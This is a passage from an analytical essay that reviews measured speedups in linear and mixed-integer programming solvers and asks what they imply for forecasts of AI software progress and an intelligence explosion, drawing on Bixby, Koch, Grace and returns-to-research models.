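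Solvers also simplify the problem before solving it, a step called presolve. In the workshop example from the first section, the constraints x ≤ 4 and 2y ≤ 12 each involve one variable, so a solver can treat them as simple limits on x and y. That leaves 3x + 2y ≤ 18 as the only other constraint, so the basis has one variable instead of three.

Better factorisation also sped up barrier codes. The order in which a program eliminates variables from a sparse system determines how many new non-zeros appear. In the 1990s CPLEX and the computer maker SGI built a barrier solver that was about 40 times faster than IBM's OSL. According to Bixby, a better elimination order contributed a factor of 3 to 4, running on eight processors contributed 4 to 5, and newer hardware contributed 3 to 4. When American Airlines and US Air considered a merger, the new solver evaluated their combined fleet in 5 minutes,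 while OSL took 3 to 4 hours. The factor from the eight processors is hard to assign to either algorithms or hardware, because it needed both new code and a new machine.

On some models, most of the improvement came within a few years. CO@Work's *Real Time Applications* (2009) describes LPs with 25,000 constraints from a next-day planning system. The 1988 version of CPLEX took more than 40 hours to solve them, the 1994 version took 18 minutes, and the 2004 version took 12 minutes.

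### Mixed-integer programs

MIP solvers improved by much larger factors because each LP in the branch-and-bound search became faster to solve and the search needed fewer LPs.

In late 2007, Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real-world models (his later slides say 1,852), using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per model. He measured the speedup from each version to the next and multiplied these to get a total speedup of more than 29,000 times. The largest single step, a factor of more than 10, came in 1998 with version 6.5. Researchers had spent some thirty years developing theory for mixed-integer programs (MIPs), but commercial solvers had used almost none of it. The CPLEX team tried to include as many of these ideas as possible in version 6.5.

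Many of the ideas were cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. For example, 2x + 2y ≤ 5 means that x + y is at most 2.5, but if x and y must be whole numbers, the limit can be tightened to 2. Bixby's slides include a supply-chain model for which the 1997 version searched 489,870 nodes, each a separate LP, and the 2007 version only 12. Huang and colleagues cite a test that switched off one kind of cut at a time. The solver slowed most without the oldest kind, which Ralph Gomory published in 1960.

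The figure of 29,000 depends heavily on how one combines the results. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly on 1,734 models and found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9. Lodi used the same time limit and apparently the same library. The direct figure is too low because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the models in time, and every failure counts as 30,000 seconds. If the new version needs 300 seconds for such a model, the recorded speedup is 100, however long the old version would have taken. Multiplying the speedups between successive versions avoids most of this truncation, but the set of models changes from one comparison to the next. Harder models are added as later versions become able to solve them, and hard models tend to gain most. The product of 29,000 is therefore not the average speedup on any fixed set of problems, and Bixby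 calls it "projected".

Later totals extend the same chain with Gurobi, a solver first released in 2009. The total reached a factor of 1.3 million in Bixby's 2017 slides, and about 6.4 million for 1991–2023 in Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*. Estimates for individual steps in the chain have varied. Bixby put the speedup from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 at a factor of 16.2 in 2012, 12.8 in 2015 and 9.3 in 2017. He compared the same two versions each time, so the most likely reason is that the test library had changed.

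### From 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues directly compared solvers from the two ends of a twenty-year period, instead of chaining together speedups between successive versions. For the "old" solver, they took the best result from CPLEX 7, Xpress 14 and, for LPs, MOSEK 3, all from 2000–2003. For the "new" solver, they took the best from the 2019–2020 versions of CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress, plus MOSEK and COPT for LPs. They ran both on the same eight-core computer. The new solver was about 9 times faster on the 56 LPs that both solved within 24 hours, and about 50 times faster on the 105 such MIPs.

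Running the same code on an old Pentium III and a new computer gave a measure of the hardware speedup. CPLEX's network simplex code, which had not changed, ran about 20 times faster on the new computer, and the barrier code of CPLEX 7 ran 21 times faster. The gain halved when other tasks kept the new computer's remaining cores busy.

Koch and colleagues say that these numbers considerably underestimate algorithmic progress. Of the 240 models in a standard MIP benchmark, 149 were too hard for any old solver to solve within a day, even on the modern machine, while the new solver needed 104 seconds on average. The factor of 50 excludes these models. The researchers declined to calculate a speedup for them because it would depend on an arbitrary time limit. Counting each failure as if it had finished at the limit gives a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a one-day limit.

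This argument is convincing for MIPs but weak for LPs, because the old solvers eventually solved every LP in the test when given enough time and memory. The comparison was also biased towards the new solvers. The LPs were in the collection because they had caused trouble, developers had tuned recent solvers on public benchmarks, and the new solvers could use eight cores while most of the old ones used one. A factor of 9 may well be too high for LPs.

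### Yearly rates

Spread evenly over the years, the factors become:

| Period and problem | Algorithms | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| LP, 1988–2004 | 3,300 (66% a year) | 1,600 (59% a year) |
| LP, 2001–2020 | 9 (12% a year) | 20 (17% a year) |
| MIP, 1991–2007, chained | 29,000 (90% a year) | |
| MIP, 1991–2007, direct | 68 (30% a year) | |
| MIP, 2001–2020 | 50 (23% a year) | 20 (17% a year) |

Forecasters have mostly seen estimates from the high end of this range. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, which summarises Katja Grace's 2013 report, reports that some mixed-integer programming (MIP) algorithms roughly doubled in speed each year.

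For LPs, progress slowed sharply in both algorithms and hardware. Measured in doublings, algorithms supplied 52% of the total gain in the first period and 42% in the second. Part of the algorithmic slowdown is due to a difference between the tests. Bixby's factor of 3,300 includes the one-off benefit of having three methods to choose from instead of one, while Koch and colleagues compare the best old method with the best new one. But even without that benefit, which Lustig put at a factor of 7.5, algorithms sped up by 46% a year in 1988–2004, nearly four times the later rate.

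### Has LP stood still since 2004?

Bixby wrote in 2012 that there had been "essentially no improvements in the standard LP algorithms" since 2004. This is compatible with the ninefold gain found by Koch and colleagues, because their study starts around 2001, when solvers were still improving quickly. They also remark that a given algorithm in a given solver often did not get faster, although the best choice available did. In 2022, Bixby still saw no significant gain between 2004 and about 2015, but he reported that simplex codes had since become about three times faster on large models, or 17% a year.

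PDLP, which Google researchers introduced in 2021, is a different kind of algorithm called a first-order method. Like a primal-dual barrier method, it keeps a plan and a set of prices, but it never solves a system of equations. Each step shifts the plan towards whatever is profitable at current prices, then raises the price of any limit the plan is about to exceed. In the workshop, starting from zero with a step size of 1/4, the plan moves to (0.75, 1.25), (1.5, 2.5) and (2.25, 3.75) while all prices stay at zero. Another move of the same size would lead to (3, 5), which needs 19 hours on the third machine when only 18 are available, so the method sets that machine's price to 1/4 and the next move is smaller.

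The only heavy work in each step is multiplying by the table of coefficients, which the thousands of small cores on a graphics chip (GPU) can share. Koch and colleagues reported that no leading solver used GPUs as of 2020, because GPUs suit dense arithmetic and the standard methods depend on extremely sparse matrices. Huang and colleagues now count GPU acceleration among the field's main recent advances.

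First-order methods also save memory. An LP called zib03, with 29 million variables, took 139 days to solve in 2009. Barrier methods needed about 256 gigabytes of memory for it because factorisation creates many new non-zeros. A first-order method has to store little more than the 104 million original coefficients, which fit into less than two gigabytes.

These methods are less accurate than barrier codes. They approach the best plan quickly at first and then slowly, so developers often report times for a relative error of one in 10,000, while barrier codes routinely reach one in 100 million. The larger error is harmless in many planning problems because their data are less exact than that anyway. It matters more in branch-and-bound, which needs a basis, because crossover takes more work when it starts from a rough answer.

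Bixby's remark was about the standard algorithms, so first-order solvers do not contradict it, but they make it a poor description of LP as a whole, at least for very large models where a rough answer is enough. It is hard to say how much of their speed comes from algorithms, because old and new solvers can no longer be compared fairly on the same machine. A simplex code from 2004 cannot run on a graphics chip, and a first-order method loses much of its advantage on an ordinary processor.

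## What do the solver speedups show about future gains from better AI software?

Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin, helped bring Bixby's measurements to a wider audience. *OR on OR* (Grötschel, 2004), a talk at a conference in Rhodes, included the averages Bixby had at the time. In January 2009 Grötschel gave a public lecture in Seattle (University of Washington, 2009). One of his slides showed the production-planning model, whose speedup was 13 times the average.

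In 2010, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) cited that model in *Designing a Digital Future*, its report on federal computing research. The council wrote that in many areas the gains from algorithms "have vastly exceeded even the dramatic performance gains due to increased processor speed". Its main example, taken from Grötschel, was that solving the model would have taken 82 years in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Of that 43-million-fold speedup, a factor of 1,000 came from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms. The council also cited his figure of a roughly 30,000-fold algorithmic improvement for MIP between 1991 and 2008. It conceded that progress in speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics is hard to quantify, because much of it is in quality and not in running time. The report, which recommended more money for computing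 research, therefore supported its claim about "many areas" with numbers from only one field.

Later retellings made stronger claims. The Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) quotes the computer scientist Edward Lazowska telling the press that algorithms "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial" and extending the point to language understanding and computer vision. Gurobi's *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future (Part 2)* credits LP algorithms with a five-million-fold gain between 1988 and 2004, but that figure is Bixby's total for algorithms and machines together.

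### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace used the same kind of data on past algorithms to get a sense of how fast AI could improve itself. She wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The report starts from the idea that the smartest minds will one day be software, and could then improve as quickly as their algorithms do. If better AI also does better AI research, the feedback might produce an "intelligence explosion". Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She also wanted to know whether progress is smooth, since large jumps would let one group get far ahead of the rest.

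| Domain | What Grace found |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | 5–15% a year in contests |
| Chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year in chess and one stone a year in Go, roughly half of it from hardware |
| Factoring | Records grew by 5.5 digits a year; hardware's share unclear |
| Physics simulations | Roughly half of the gain from hardware |
| Operations research | Some MIP algorithms doubled in speed each year |
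| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy |

She estimated that, overall, algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, mostly in small steps that form a fairly smooth curve over time. She called the report "a collection of first glances". AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the estimate "with low confidence" and noted that machine learning had sped up since.

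Grace's main example from operations research is MIP rather than LP, and it comes from Bixby's test of CPLEX versions from 1991 to 2007. Bixby multiplied the speedups between successive versions to get a factor of 29,000. That is 14.8 doublings in 16 years, which fits Grace's statement that MIP solvers "roughly doubled in speed each year". Lodi's direct comparison implies only one doubling every 2.6 years, and the true rate is probably between the two.

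The famous LP numbers have a much smaller place in Grace's report, under the heading "Nonspecific Reports of Large Speedups". She had Bixby's factors of 3,300 and 1,600 but not the years they covered, so she had to guess the period from the size of the hardware gain. She calculated that solving Grötschel's production-planning model had become about twice as fast each year, and judged that he had "very likely" chosen it to show a large speedup.

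Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, extended Grace's MIP case to 21 years and found a doubling every 13 months. They call this progress in linear programming, although all 1,892 problems in the benchmark are MIPs. They say they know of no related field with more measured algorithmic progress over that period, so the case belongs at the top of the range.

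The results from the SAT contests were very different. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. The organisers run all entries on fixed hardware, and Grace used 190,074 running times on 3,015 problems from the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Performance improved by 5–15% a year, a rate that doubles it every 5 to 14 years. Progress looked much faster in surveys whose authors had picked their problems afterwards. This comparison is about the most direct evidence of a selection effect in her report, since the field is the same and the main difference is who chose the problems, and when.

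Even so, 5–15% may be too low for SAT over a longer period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider, who rebuilt a computer from 1999 and ran solvers from 2019 on it. These solved about as many problems as early-2000s solvers did on a computer from 2019. On that evidence, two decades of better algorithms improved SAT solving about as much as two decades of better hardware.

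### Comparing algorithms with hardware

Grace's 50–100% can be checked against the solver data by dividing the logarithm of the algorithmic speedup by the logarithm of the hardware speedup. This ratio is the number of doublings from algorithms for each doubling from hardware. Dividing the speedups themselves is misleading because the result depends on the length of the period. If algorithms become 2 times faster each year and machines 1.5 times, the quotient of the speedups is 1.3 after one year and 18 after ten, while the ratio of their logarithms is 1.7 in both cases.

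| Source | Algorithms | Machines | Ratio of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, average LP, 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 1.1 |
| Koch and colleagues, LP, 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Koch and colleagues, MIP, 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 1.3 |
| PCAST, one LP model, 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 |

Grace's range corresponds to ratios of 0.5 to 1. The LP averages fall on either side of 1, and MIP lies above it. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a speedup factor of 780,000 from MIP algorithms since 1991 and 570,000 from hardware since 1993, a ratio of about 1 in doublings. Her estimate was if anything slightly low for solvers. Algorithms and hardware contributed about equally. Even for the model that PCAST used to show that algorithms had "vastly exceeded" processors, algorithms contributed only three doublings for every two from hardware.

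The MIP ratio is less certain than it looks. If we include the models that the old solvers could not finish, the ratio is 1.2 with a one-hour time limit and 1.9 with a one-day limit.

The ratio can also stay fairly steady while progress slows sharply. Between Bixby's period and Koch's, the LP ratio fell only from 1.1 to 0.7, because hardware progress slowed along with algorithmic progress. So a forecaster who assumes that AI software will keep pace with hardware still needs a hardware forecast. The assumption may also fail if hardware stops improving, because the two could have moved together for a reason that would no longer hold.

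### Are linear solvers typical?

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, criticised PCAST for generalising from linear solvers and set out to survey algorithms as a whole. Using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they grouped algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They included only families important enough for a textbook author to discuss. This is a much better way to choose cases than starting from the ones that became famous for improving.

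They counted an algorithm as an improvement if it lowered the worst-case growth of running time with the size of the input, n. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n steps counts, while making the same method three times faster does not. By this standard an average family improved only 1.44 times after its first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson converted the improvements into yearly rates and compared them with the speed of computer chips from 1978 to 2017:

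| Input size | Median family's gain per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Rates of improvement were spread very unevenly around the median. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. These gains came in rare, large steps, unlike the smooth curves that Grace described. Hernandez and Brown point out that the MIP record is smooth partly because it averages over many problems.

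LP models often have around a million variables or constraints, so the middle row is the natural comparison. Koch's 12% a year for LP is close to the median of 15%, while Bixby's 66% is far above it. The comparison is rough, though, because the survey's criterion fits linear programming badly. The step from the simplex method to Khachiyan's ellipsoid method would count as a huge improvement, even though it didn't help users. Steepest-edge pricing and better handling of zeros made real solvers much faster but wouldn't count as improvements.

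Sherry and Thompson checked whether their method overlooks constant factors. They reconstructed the number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families and found almost the same gains. This shows that newer algorithms don't usually have large hidden constant factors. The check doesn't measure the gains from years of engineering on a single method, which produced much of the progress in LP. The survey is strong evidence against treating any one field as typical, but it can't show where LP solvers would rank if someone timed the software in all 113 families.

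### How far the comparison with AI holds

LP is an attractive guide to AI mainly because its record is long and testers could separate software gains from hardware gains. Many experts thought LP software was nearly finished before its largest measured speedups, which shows that experts can underestimate the gains that remain. But progress stalled after 2004, so it is also risky to assume that a fast trend will continue. Neither the speedups nor the stall was obvious in advance.

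How solvers improved may be a better guide to future AI software than how much they improved. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes progress in solvers as cumulative, with no single technique behind it. If AI software improves in the same way, a group that finds one good idea would gain only a modest lead. The tenfold jump in MIP speed in 1998 is a partial exception, because it came from a single release that put many ideas to use.

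The most obvious problem with the comparison is selection bias. People noticed LP because it had improved so much, and Grace says the same of MIP. She replies that an optimistic sample is still useful for showing the high end, as long as readers treat it that way. That is reasonable for her purpose, since a fast intelligence explosion is the case that most needs preparation, but it doesn't justify using the solver figures as a central forecast.

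Solvers also have a fixed task. The best profit in the workshop example is 36 whichever program finds it, so speed is nearly all that developers can improve. AI users care more about what a system can do, and Grace warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones. The difference is smaller than it seems, because faster MIP solvers also solved problems that had been out of reach, and AI researchers convert improvements in quality into "effective compute", the amount of extra computing that would have had the same effect. This puts AI progress on a scale similar to that of solver speedups, but the conversion depends on a model of how performance grows with computing, while solver speedups can be measured by timing the programs.

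A measured gain also depends on the size of the problem. In Sherry and Thompson's data, the total improvement in nearest-neighbour search (finding the stored item most similar to a given one) is a factor of 15 for 100 items and about 4 million for 100 million items. Gains also grew with problem size for the airlift models in Lustig's tests. AI developers keep building larger systems, so the gains at large scale are the relevant ones, but developers may need larger computers to achieve them. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that one reason software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates is that better machines let researchers try more complex algorithms. The solver tests can't rule this out, because running an old and a new program on one modern computer shows how much the software improved, but not whether anyone would have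 written the new program if computers had stayed as they were in 1988.

### Returns to research effort

For an intelligence explosion, the rate of progress matters less than how progress responds to additional research. Grace recognised this but collected mostly outputs, because inputs are harder to measure. Economists usually study the question with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

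growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder further gains become as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the return to research effort.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same machines. The formula then gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. If r is below 1, growth slows down.

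Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record the strength of each version and the number of tests they run. These data gave an estimate of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With the fitted values of λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, a doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 6%. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, so r is 1.25 and a doubling raises the growth rate by about 6%. The differences between these exponents are small and well within the uncertainty of the estimates, but they lead to opposite long-run outcomes.

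Erdil and colleagues also studied LP, using the ninefold speedup from Koch and colleagues (one doubling every 6.3 years) and measuring effort by the number of authors who had published on the subject. Epoch AI reports that the median estimate of r was above 1 for LP, SAT, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but not significantly above 1 for any of them. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

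The LP estimate is weak evidence that r is above 1. It rests on a single growth rate, which depends heavily on the period chosen. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Koch's figure corresponds to continuous growth of 11% a year and Bixby's to 51%, so using Bixby's would make the estimate 4.6 times as large for the same growth in the number of authors. Dividing the growth rates can also give a badly wrong answer. For Stockfish it gives 2.4, nearly three times the result of the full analysis, and the LP data are too sparse for a full analysis.

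Counting authors also misses much of the work, because engineers at CPLEX and Gurobi produced many of the gains and commercial developers don't have to publish what they do. Some of the research was also decades old by the time it made solvers faster. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces Bixby's chart of MIP speedups, which labels the 1998 jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog". Comparing that jump with the effort of the late 1990s alone would make research look far more productive than it was. AI research may have a similar backlog, but developers can use it up only once.

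### Measurements from AI itself

Recent estimates of AI progress no longer depend on LP. Ho and colleagues review the solver studies by Bixby and Koch as background, then estimate progress from language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise proposes measuring efficiency gains directly from data on model training. It cites an estimated threefold gain per year for pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and a 2026 estimate by Ho of a tenfold gain per year for all the software involved in building a model.

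Both rates are far above any of the LP averages. A factor of 3 a year means a doubling every 7.6 months, and a factor of 10 means one every 3.6 months, which is faster than any rate in the range Grace considered. A forecast of AI software progress based on solvers would have been much too low, even with Bixby's fastest MIP figures. The AI estimates are also less reliable than solver tests. According to the same paper, figures for the computing used by models since 2024 are uncertain, and researchers can't check the estimates by rerunning two programs on one machine, as they can with solvers.

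Even with better output data, research effort would still be hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts three inputs to research: human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research. It weights the growth of each by its share of spending, and asks laboratories to publish the figures needed to do this. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models still range from below 1 to above 1, and concludes that targeted experiments would be more useful than further analysis of such data.

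Experiments could test how far AI researchers can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research as needing both thinking and computing. If the two are strong complements, so that a shortage of one limits the value of the other, adding millions of AI researchers would achieve little without more computers to run their experiments. LP offers little guidance here because testing a solver takes little computing power. Even if every one of the 1,892 models in Bixby's MIP test had run to the limit of 30,000 seconds, a hundred ordinary computers could have tested a new version in a week. Solver developers could therefore try many ideas, while an AI laboratory may need a large cluster to find out whether one idea still works at full scale.
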